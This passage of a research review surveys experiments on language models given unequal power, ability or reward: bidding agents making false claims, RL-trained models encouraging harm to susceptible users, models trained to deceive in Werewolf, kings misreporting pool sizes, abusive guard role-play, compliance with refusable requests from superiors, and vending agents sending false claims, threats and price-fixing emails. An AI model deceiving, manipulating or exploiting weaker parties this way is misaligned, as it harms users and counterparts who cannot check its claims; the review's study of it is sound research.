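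That conclusion has two problems. All ten scenarios were bidding contests in which the prompt allowed lying, so the new situations were not very different from the old one. The experiment also hardly tested an honest strategy, because advising the agents to be honest did not make them honest. With that advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after reflecting without guidance, although they made them in fewer turns.

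Anything that carried over was in the text of the instructions. Without the new instructions, the model would behave as it had before, so the study shows a portable strategy for winning bids but no change in the model's dispositions.

### What earlier safety training protects

Models with the same reward can end up behaving very differently because they start from different habits. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied this in models trained without rivals. They trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the predicted satisfaction of simulated users as the reward. Half of the users wanted sound advice or a balanced answer. The others wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as start smoking, or wanted the model to endorse their politics.

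Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more a model encouraged harm, or took the user's side politically, with the second group than with the first. This comes close to measuring whether a model exploits the weak. A model did not have to give harmful encouragement to please these users, since it could also raise its reward in other ways, for instance by asking them questions. Whether larger models exploited them more depended on the environment:

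| Environment | How a model could recognise a susceptible user | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy chatbot | Notes describing the patient as easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General advice | A style of writing that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | A style of writing that shows entrenched views | +0.72 |

To find out why the direction changed, Eshuijs and colleagues made the general-advice environment more like therapy one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater exploitation. When they also added notes about the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, larger models exploited users less than smaller ones did, as in the therapy environment. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to an explicit warning and at noticing subtle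 signs that somebody wants flattery.

The training was "on-policy", meaning that a model learned only from responses it had generated itself. If earlier safety training makes a harmful response very unlikely, the model rarely produces one for reward to strengthen. In the therapy environment, two 7-billion-parameter models that had not gone through chat and safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, whereas 7-billion-parameter chat models exploited users little or not at all. Size alone therefore does not explain why the larger chat models were less exploitative than the smallest ones. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training teaches a model more than safety.

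This protection can also fail without warning. Three of the Qwen models began with no measurable tendency to exploit susceptible users. The one with 4 billion parameters stayed that way for half of its training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest models. In Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, good behaviour at the start also did not guarantee good behaviour later.

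The trained models treated people differently according to how susceptible they seemed. This is closer to a disposition to exploit the weak than anything in the bidding or sales experiments. But the susceptible users were also the ones who rewarded harmful encouragement, so a model could have learned what each kind of user rewards without learning anything general about weakness. Moving a trained model to another environment could have helped separate these explanations, but Eshuijs and colleagues did not do this.

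### Reading and steering a group

Training against others can also teach a model skills useful for both cooperation and exploitation. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon. Some players in these games secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others have to identify them through discussion and votes.

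Rewarding a model only for winning did not work reliably. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88, then fell to 0.38 by the end of training. A win depends on what many players say and do, so a model can learn little from the final result about which of its own messages helped.

Models learned better when the reward was for a specific skill. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct guesses about hidden roles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In One Night Werewolf, they also trained models to play the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wants to protect it. The Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted against that player. All five models improved at this, by between 2.1% and 28.7%. The rules gave the Minion more information than its victims, and it was rewarded for using that advantage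 against them, so this is evidence that training can teach models to exploit others when the reward is designed for it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained whole teams of innocent players to identify the werewolves and coordinate their votes. The trained team won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other models playing the werewolves. These skills carried over to new opponents in the same game. Human raters who read transcripts also judged the trained team's play more effective, but no human played against it. Parts of the paper are still in draft, including one model's training curve, which is a placeholder until a stable run finishes.

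In some of the Avalon runs, the model kept the same role throughout training. Only the Assassin, who can win at the end by naming a particular hidden opponent, improved steadily. It learned to agree briefly with the others during the game and save its effort for the final guess. Zhang and colleagues did not then give the trained Assassin a different role, so it is unknown whether the model would have kept this habit in another role.

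### Equal rivals, unequal audiences

The rivals in most of these experiments have equal power, but the people or models they can take advantage of often do not.

| Experiment | Power among the competitors | Who was open to exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piche and colleagues | Equal | Partners that do not retaliate or that believe a lie |
| El and Zou | Equal | An audience that cannot check the source |
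| Ying and colleagues | Different abilities, but equal chances to persuade | A client who cannot see the bidders' true profiles |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | No competitors | Users who want harmful encouragement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unequal information, depending on role | Players who do not know the hidden roles |

Piche and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that agents can learn greedy behaviour without unequal power. Their models had identical rules, rewards and abilities, and naive training still made them greedy. Similarly, players with equal beams learned to shoot each other in Gathering. If models trained under unequal power became greedy, an experimenter would need to train a comparison group with equal power before attributing the greed to inequality.

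The evidence on deception is weaker. El and Zou's competing texts had equal chances, and Ying and colleagues' bidders had roughly equal chances, but in both cases the writer knew things that the audience did not. Information is a form of power, so the writers had an advantage over the audience they deceived. An experimenter could test whether this advantage mattered by showing the audience the product description or the bidder's true costs. False claims would then probably lose votes, and training might teach accuracy instead. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

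None of the five studies varied how unequal the parties were during training while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show whether greater inequality would have produced more exploitation or longer-lasting habits.

El and Zou's results suggest a limit to Millidge's condition that many agents should have roughly equal power. In their experiment, the audience could not check claims or remember earlier lies, so a misleading text did not harm its writer's reputation. Adding more sellers of equal strength would not by itself protect such an audience, and could give each seller another reason to exaggerate.

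## Language models placed in unequal roles

Researchers can vary power with much less compute if they skip the training. They take a finished model, tell it that it is a king or a peasant, and see what it does. Any difference between the king's behaviour and the peasants' is then due to the role. These experiments show how much exploitation to expect from models that nobody has deliberately trained under unequal power, but they can't show what such training does to a model.

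### Bosses and kings among people

The most informative of these experiments adapts a game for people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 undergraduates into 70 anonymous groups of four, and each group played once for money. In the common-pool version, a group starts with $120. Each player can take up to $30 in steps of $3, but money loses two-thirds of its value when somebody takes it. The players then share whatever is left equally. If player *i* takes $z_i$, that player earns

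$$\frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{120 - \sum_j z_j}{4}$$

Taking $3 gives the taker $1 and costs every player 75 cents, so the taker comes out 25 cents ahead and the other three lose $2.25 between them. Each player earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everybody takes the maximum.

Cox and colleagues compared three power structures:

- Four "citizens" choose at the same time.
- Three "workers" choose first. A "boss" sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
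- Three "peasants" choose first. A "king" sees what they took and can then take everything that is left.

Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of citizens (p = 0.71), although there were only eight boss groups and nine citizen groups. Groups with a king earned much less. Peasants left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could each have taken, so the king found about $70 in the pool and took about $48 of it. Under the payoff rule, the king earned about $21.60 and each peasant about $11, all less than the $30 each would have earned if nobody had taken anything.

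A second version had the same possible payoffs, but the money began as private property. Each player owned $10 and could contribute some of it to a fund that tripled in value, and a king could take from the fund. These kings took an average of $0.63 from it. The comparable figure for the common pool is $18.16, because kings there took about $48 and the ordinary limit was $30. Cox and colleagues suggest that kings felt more generous towards peasants who had given money than towards those who had taken it. If so, human restraint depends on the setting as well as on power, as it did for the Orma. But across the games with a boss or a king, the amount the first movers left did not significantly predict what the last player took, which counts against an explanation based on returning kindness.

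When people play the game repeatedly, they also earn less under unequal power. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, found that the loss was greater when players took from a common fund than when they paid into one. The first movers earned less than the powerful player only in the taking version.

### The same game with language models

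In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, from May 2026, four copies of one language model play the common-pool game for up to twelve rounds. The money left after each round doubles, up to $120, so the pool refills completely if the players leave at least $60. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A fourth condition lets the king announce the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false. The players cannot otherwise communicate.

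Eleven models played each condition five times. The table shows the share of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
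| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with the game among equals, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport. Few models behaved like the average. Six of the eleven never lost the pool under a boss, and seven always lost it under a king. GPT-5 is in both groups, so whether its pool survived depended on whether the last player had a $30 limit.

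The five games per condition provide less evidence than five independent games would. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely output every time, and several models then played games that ended with identical totals. Gemini's five successes with a king are therefore little more evidence than a single success. When the researchers allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's success rate with a king fell from 100% to 80%.

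The effect of misreporting is also smaller than it appears from the averages. In the six models that the researchers analysed in most detail, games with a misreporting king were only 0.7 rounds shorter than games with an ordinary king, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Misreporting had a clearer effect on how the money was divided, as misreporting kings took a larger share of what the peasants left. These kings were told that the figure they announced did not need to be true, and they gave a false one in 108 of 115 rounds. Most announced too little, which encouraged the peasants to hold back. In one game, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing. The lie protected the pool, at least in that round, so a count of false announcements is a poor measure of exploitation.

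### What a selfish king would do

Suppose the peasants take $15 each, or $45 in total, leaving $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns 75/3 = $25 and the game is over. If the king takes $15, it earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the $60 left in the pool doubles to $120. As long as the peasants go on taking $45, the king's choices compare like this:

| King's plan | Earnings per round | Total over twelve rounds |
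| --- | --- | --- |
| Take $75 at once | $25, once | $25 |
| Take $15 every round | $20 | $240 |
| Take $15 for eleven rounds, then $75 | $20, then $25 | $245 |

A far-sighted king that cared only about money would therefore show restraint until the last round and then take everything. In the formula for Grim, R is 20, T is 25 and P is 0, so restraint pays whenever the chance of another round is at least 5/25, or 0.2. The peasants don't need to be able to hurt the king, because losing the pool is punishment enough. This makes the game very different from the dilemmas in which retaliation does a strong player little harm. A king that destroys the pool before the last round is acting against its own financial interest.

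As king, GPT-4o played close to the ideal strategy for a selfish player. It usually took between $15 and $20 a round through round 11, then about $75 in round 12. In one game it explained, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". Preserving the pool for eleven rounds therefore does not prove that the king was being kind.

A boss can exploit its workers without the pool collapsing, and a survival rate can't detect this. In the boss condition, GPT-5's boss took about $30 every round while its workers took about $9 each, which leaves $63, enough for the pool to refill. At those rates, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 for everyone if all four take $15. The workers gave up part of their share so the boss could take more, and the arrangement lasted for the whole game. The pattern was similar for four of the other five models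 that never lost the pool under a boss. Their bosses took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 67% to 98% of rounds, while their workers did so in 7% to 12%. The exception was GPT-4o, whose boss mostly kept to an equal share.

This is the pattern of domination and submission that the simple hypothesis predicts, and it appeared without any training under a boss. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found a similar pattern among people, in which extortion brought the stronger player a substantial gain.

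With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants had the advantage over the king. They took more than $15 each in every round, and the king took less than its share in about eleven of every twelve rounds. If each peasant takes $18, for example, the king can take only $6 without shrinking the pool, so it earns $17 a round and the peasants earn $21. The king's right to take the whole pool is worth less than it appears when the pool has to last, because the king has the most to lose from taking everything and peasants who move first can exploit that.

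### Why so many pools collapsed

The evidence points mostly to two causes of the collapses: the kings failed to look ahead, and peasants who expected the worst took the money first. There is less support for the explanations that the kings wanted to exploit the peasants or were acting the part of a king.

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of short-sightedness. In one game its peasants left $78, and its king correctly calculated that taking $72 would earn it $25.50 that month. The king wrote that the remaining $6 was a reasonable amount for regeneration, but the game ended there. The model was capable of better planning. The researchers gave six of the models 50 questions about whether to grab the money or follow a sustainable plan over several rounds, and each model chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also got every question right on a test of how much a player can sustainably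 take.

The instructions may have encouraged short-sightedness. As published, they give a formula for the payoff "this month", set no goal for the full twelve months and leave out the rule that a pool below $12 is lost. Under the rules it was given, GPT-4o-mini's king could expect its $6 to become $12. But citizens had the same monthly formula, and ten of the eleven models never lost the pool when the players were equals. One reason for the difference is that a king has more to gain from taking more. If the other three players take $15 each, a citizen who takes $30 instead of $15 gains $1.25 that round, while a king who takes everything gains $5.

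Peasants who expected the king to take whatever they left could destroy the pool even if the king was harmless. A peasant with this expectation does best by taking the maximum of $30, and several models reasoned this way. One of o3's peasants wrote that the remainder "will almost certainly be taken by the king". If all three peasants take the maximum, only $30 is left. Even if the king then takes nothing, the pool grows back only to $60, and the peasants can take all of that in the next round. The kings played by o3 were among the most restrained, taking about a fifth of what the peasants left in the first round, so o3's peasants misjudged what a copy of their own model would do.

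The fear was better founded in GPT-5's games. The kings took $25.80 on average in the first round, when the pool could refill completely only if they took about $13 or less. The peasants usually began taking more than their share in the second round. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* attributes the collapse of these games mainly to peasants who took the money preemptively, but some of them were probably reacting to what the king had already done.

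In Llama's games, the peasants took $15 each, the king took $60, and the pool recovered only to $30. The peasants then cut back to $9 each, which was still far too much for a pool of that size.

To test the role-play explanation, the researchers replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" and "Agent A". Behaviour barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's renamed king took 98.3% of what was left and destroyed the pool in all five games, while GPT-4o's took 30.0% and preserved it in all five. This is good evidence that the word "king" was not responsible for these two models' behaviour. But they were the models least likely to change, because they were already at the extremes, with GPT-4o-mini's king taking nearly everything and GPT-4o never losing the pool. GPT-5 would have been a more revealing test because it behaved so differently under a boss and a king.

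The researchers also had two people read 360 samples of the models' written reasoning and label each as prosocial or individualistic. They labelled 80% of GPT-5's reasoning prosocial when it was a boss, 25% when it was a king and 0% when it was a king who could misreport. Unequal power also affected the reasoning of GPT-5's subordinates, which went from 90% prosocial under a boss to 35% under a king. However, the labels don't show whether a king was selfish. The readers labelled 90% of the reasoning of GPT-4o's king prosocial, largely because it discussed sustainability and long-term welfare, but a selfish king with eleven rounds left would also discuss sustainability. In one game, GPT-4o's king took nothing in its first move and gave its goal as "to maximize my payoff over the long term".

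These explanations matter for training. A king that destroys the pool because it looks only one month ahead would probably stop if training rewarded its total earnings. It would have learned to preserve the pool, but it might take as much from the peasants as the pool could stand, as GPT-5's boss did from its workers.

### How the kings compare with people

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that GPT-4o's king behaved most like a human one, because it took $17.40 in the first round and human kings took $18.16. That comparison rests on a mistake. Cox and colleagues plotted each king's decision as $30 minus the amount taken, so the figure of $18.16 is how far kings went beyond $30. They really took about $48. The peasants' figures are also per person and not the total left in the pool, since GPT-4o-mini's king could hardly have taken $72.60 out of the $15.20 listed beside it. With both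 corrections, the first round looks like this:

| King | Left by the peasants | Taken by the king | King's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| People | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |

Three of the six models were greedier than people and three were more restrained. This comparison is not fair, because the human kings played only once, so taking more could not hurt them later, whereas the models had eleven rounds left. A fairer comparison is with a model in its last round, when GPT-4o's king took about $75. The human kings left nearly a third of the money in the pool, although only their scruples, or perhaps confusion about the rules, stopped them from taking it.

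### Guards and prisoners

In an earlier experiment, *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had one model play a prison guard and another a prisoner, which are much more loaded roles than boss or king. They based it on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, a famous and much-criticised study that ended early because students playing guards abused students playing prisoners.

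The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Campedelli and colleagues gave the guard an abusive personality, a respectful one or none, and the prisoner a rebellious personality, a peaceful one or none. Each of the 2,000 conversations had 19 messages, and the guard always spoke first and last. The five models were small by the standards of 2026 and often couldn't stay in their roles. 90.5% of Mistral's conversations and 72.75% of Mixtral's failed, for instance because the prisoner began speaking as the guard, so the researchers analysed only the other three models.

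| Model | Prisoner won yard time | Prisoner won an escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 65% | 3% |
| Command R | 51% | 5% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 6.5% |

Most models playing prisoners with the goal of escaping never tried to persuade the guard. Llama 3 didn't try in 91% of cases. This may be submission, or it may only reflect a sensible guess that no guard would agree.

Software then scored the messages for toxicity, harassment and violence. The guard's personality had a particularly strong effect on these scores, while the prisoner's goal made almost no difference. Abusive language also appeared when the researchers gave neither player a personality, so the roles alone could produce it.

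The guard and prisoner roles were enough to produce hostility in models trained on text about prisons. In half of the scenarios, the researchers also told the models that the study was inspired by the Stanford experiment, and in half they warned that the conversation might contain abusive language. A model trained on accounts of that experiment could imitate them. The guards had nothing to gain from abuse, so these conversations measure hostility more than exploitation. They are the strongest case for the role-play explanation, which was less likely in the king game because its names were neutral.

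### Speaking to superiors and subordinates

Most working relationships are less extreme than a prison. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, 2026) had six models play 14 unequal pairs, such as a bishop and a priest or a lab director and a technician. They looked for four habits that psychologists have reported in people.

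Two of these concern style. People with more power tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and four of the six models did the same. The gap was widest in GPT-4.1, where "I", "me" and similar words made up 2.3% of subordinates' words and 1.7% of superiors'. People with less power also tend to match the other speaker's use of words such as articles and prepositions, but the models showed no significant difference between ranks in this matching. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* overstates the result by reporting that lower-status agents did more of it.

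The other two habits matter more for safety. In one test, a model tried to change its partner's mind, and in the other it sent its partner a request that models are supposed to refuse. The requests came from a standard set, and some were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the partner gave in, and agreed with human judges in about 80% of cases.

| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
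| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The effect of rank is small but fairly convincing, since all 12 differences go the same way. A superior's rank added 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points to persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 to compliance, and the models refused about nine in ten requests regardless of who made them. The larger models were less swayed by a superior's arguments than the smallest ones, but they were not consistently better at refusing a superior's requests, since GPT-4.1 had the widest gap in compliance.

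Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, also reports that instructions to ignore differences in power reduced deference in the GPT models but not in the open ones. Models that had gone through preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, behaved much like models that had gone through only an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Dolan takes this similarity as a sign that models pick up deference from human text during their initial training. That is plausible, but both groups had been through the earlier stage of fine-tuning, so the deference could have come from that stage instead.

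The superiors in these conversations had job titles but couldn't dismiss anyone or cut anyone's pay. They therefore had no power as defined here, and the models were deferring to status. In the king game with neutral names, by contrast, one player had a great deal of power and no title. Models responded to both, but the differences between boss and king were far larger than any effect of a job title. The experiments measure different things, so a strict comparison isn't possible, but a developer worried about exploitation would probably learn more by varying a model's power over others than by varying its title.

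### Managers, elections and formal authority

All eleven models in the boss-and-king game are older than the strongest systems of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest later study. It tested six models in a game about contributing to a common fund, adding institutions such as private messages, managers and elections one at a time.

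Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably from the start. Grok cooperated 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time once a manager could punish it. A test that always included a manager would have missed this difference between Grok and Claude. The king game has the same problem, because its peasants and workers might stop showing restraint if nobody ranked above them.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) puts agents in positions of formal authority and checks 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. It suggests that such failures may depend less on which model holds office than on the institution around it. The boss-and-king game partly supports this. Across the six models with the most detailed results, a $30 limit on the last player increased the pool's average duration from 4.5 rounds to 8.2, with no change to the models. But under identical rules, one model's king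 preserved the pool in every game and another's destroyed it in the first round, so the model can matter just as much.

Elections are supposed to give the weak the collective power to remove a bad ruler, which peasants in the king game lack. Seyedin and colleagues found that when every player came from the same model family, the first manager to win an election stayed in office indefinitely. The voters may have had no reason to complain. But near-identical models may also tend to vote alike, and elections offer little protection if no one ever votes to remove the manager.

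## Language models of unequal ability or unequal reward

In the game with bosses and kings, the rules gave one player more power. Even when the rules treat everyone alike, one model may reason or bargain better than another. Bargaining studies suggest that this advantage often gives the stronger model power over the weaker one's earnings, but a study of competing businesses found no sign that stronger models exploit weaker ones.

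### What a weaker negotiator loses

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models haggled over real products, from electronics to houses. Both models knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget it was supposed to keep secret. As a baseline, one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides. Compared with that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 paid 7% to 14% less when it bought from three weaker models and received about 1% to 2% more when it sold to them. The 7% to 14% is the fall in the sale price, although the paper describes it as the seller's lost earnings. The seller's profit would have fallen by a larger percentage, because it still had to cover its costs.

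Some buyers revealed their budget when sellers asked for it early on, and the sellers then raised the price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Weak models also violated their limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases.

Similar losses occurred with real belongings in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell for them, with a budget of $100 each and no chance to step in once trading began. The company ran four parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku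 was.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The price estimates cover only sales that took place, so part of Opus's gain may have come from finding better partners rather than bargaining harder.

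These losses are borderline exploitation. Haiku could have refused any deal, and its users may have preferred most of the deals to none, but the users could not prevent losses that neither they nor Haiku could see.

### Ability compared with patience

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared a gap in ability with a disadvantage written into the rules. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate how much the buyer will order and what it will pay. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

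The table shows how the profit divided when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini played each role.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |

Against GPT-5.2, a seller loses about 14 percentage points by using the weaker model, and a buyer loses about 3. Weak sellers also lost more than weak buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Private information can't explain both results, because the seller had it in one study and the buyer had it in the other.

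A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its share of the profit when it traded with other companies' models. Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the Alibaba models in the study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the strongest OpenAI and Google models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when it sold to its rivals.

Liang and Xu also told both players how much each would lose by waiting. Each round of delay reduced a deal's value to a player by 10% to 60%, depending on the setting. The impatient player loses more by refusing an offer, so the patient one has power over it. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer's share was about 67% if the seller was the impatient one and about 26% if the buyer was. This gap of about 40 points is much larger than the 17-point gap between the two mixed pairings in the table.

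The more powerful side usually took less than it could have. When copies of the same model bargained, theory predicted that a very impatient buyer would get about 13% of the profit, but it got 40%. A buyer facing a very impatient seller was predicted to get 91% but got 71%. The stronger side may have been showing restraint or may have failed to work out how strong its position was.

The paper reports that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how players divided the profit, and capability for only 8%. These figures understate how much a gap in ability can matter, because they come from games between copies of the same model, which are equally able. The analysis also explained only about 15% of the total variation.

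A weak model can lose money even against an equally weak opponent. In the same games between copies of a model, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models and in none between the strongest. Most of these losses came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering.

Speed can matter more than skill or quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market where some agents shopped for consumers and others represented businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. This hurts customers and any business whose better offer arrives later.

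### Misconduct among vending-machine businesses

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured whether models deceived, manipulated or threatened one another, whereas the bargaining studies measured who got the better deal. They used Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models, usually four at a time, run rival vending-machine businesses at one location. Each model starts with $500, sets its own prices, buys stock from outside suppliers and tries to make a profit over a simulated year. The models can email one another and transfer money or goods. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

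Over 20 simulated years, 13 models sent one another 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and about 21% involved price-fixing.

Li and colleagues found little evidence that stronger models exploited weaker ones. They ranked 12 of the models by how much profit each made when it ran a vending business alone. How far the sender ranked above the recipient made almost no difference to how likely an email was to be misaligned (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no association; p = 0.91). Higher-ranked models did not send a larger proportion of misaligned emails either (correlation −0.07).

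Two other conditions did predict misconduct. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when at least one of the partner's last five emails had been misaligned. Either condition would raise a 10% chance of misconduct to about 15%.

The link with a partner's misconduct is the stronger finding. It persisted when Li and colleagues compared each model with its own conduct at other times in the same simulation (odds ratio 1.42), so it does not arise only because some models behave worse than others. It isn't necessarily retaliation, because if one model proposes fixing prices and another agrees, both emails can count as misaligned even though neither model has wronged the other.

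The link with low stock is less certain. With labels from two other judge models, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither differed reliably from 1. In an exploratory analysis, low stock was linked to manipulation but not to false claims. A business running out of stock depends more on its rivals, so some of the manipulation may have come from models in a weak position rather than a strong one.

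### How strong the null result is

Li and colleagues' ranking may not identify the models that had the most power. It uses the profit each model earned running a shop without competitors, which measures a different skill from persuading or deceiving a rival. Several of the models that did best alone also lost the most profit when they had to compete.

The tests could easily have missed a real effect. With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant. When Li and colleagues repeated the test of the capability gap with the other two judges, the 95% intervals ran from 0.40 to 1.60 and from 0.58 to 2.52, wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction.

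The emails are also an imprecise measure of exploitation, because a proposal to fix prices harms customers more than the rival who receives it. Manipulation and threats are closer to exploitation, but they made up fewer than 50 of the 325 misaligned emails.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main judge read summaries of the reasoning behind 131 of these emails and found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. The other judges found such an intention in 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank ledger that the sender could consult, and in 73% of cases the sender had looked at it within the previous simulated day. Careless record-keeping could produce this pattern. But the summaries can leave out a model's real reasons, and the main judge also found 69 harmless-looking emails whose senders had reasoned about misleading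 the recipient. If stronger models hide their deception better, the main count would not include it.

The overall rate of misaligned emails depends little on the judge. Judges from Google and OpenAI put it at 11.5% and 10.4%. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also a competitor, but it does not seem to have favoured itself, since it had the highest rate of misaligned emails. However, the judges' agreement does not show that they are accurate. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand and considered seven misaligned, and each judge caught only four of those seven.

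### When ability gives control

The null result is consistent with the bargaining studies because the two measure different outcomes. A seller can take more from a weak buyer by honestly holding out for a high price, without sending any misaligned emails. Conversely, a false claim counts as misaligned even if the recipient ignores it and loses nothing.

Ability may also have given models less control over their rivals in the Arena than in Liang and Xu's game, where both players got nothing without an agreement, so either could leave the other with nothing by refusing. A vending business can ignore a rival's email, order from an outside supplier and keep selling. A more capable rival has little control over the business unless the business needs something from it.

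*Project Deal* complicates this explanation because its agents could also walk away, yet Haiku's users still got worse prices. Being able to walk away protects an agent only if it can recognise a bad offer. A gap in ability may therefore matter when the weaker agent either needs the deal or cannot judge it. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The Arena's records could help test whether dependence matters more than ability. If it does, well-stocked models should manipulate rivals that are running out of stock, even when those rivals are more capable. Li and colleagues checked whether the sender was short of stock, but not whether the recipient was. Researchers could also add up what each model gained or lost in trades with each rival.

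### Helping for a smaller share

Two equally able agents can have different reasons to help each other if one gets more of the reward. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for what happens when effort is burdensome, hard for others to observe, and mainly benefits someone else.

Each of two agents chooses from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, but doing so reduces its reward by *k* and requires giving up a small task worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. If both agents make the right final choice, they earn a team reward of 1, and the agent deciding whether to help gets a share α of it.

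In the main test, a fixed script played the partner, so that helping always led to team success and not helping always led to failure. The agent earned 0.15 for its own correct choice either way. Its payoffs were

$$\text{help: } 0.15 + \alpha - k \qquad\qquad \text{do not help: } 0.15 + 0.35$$

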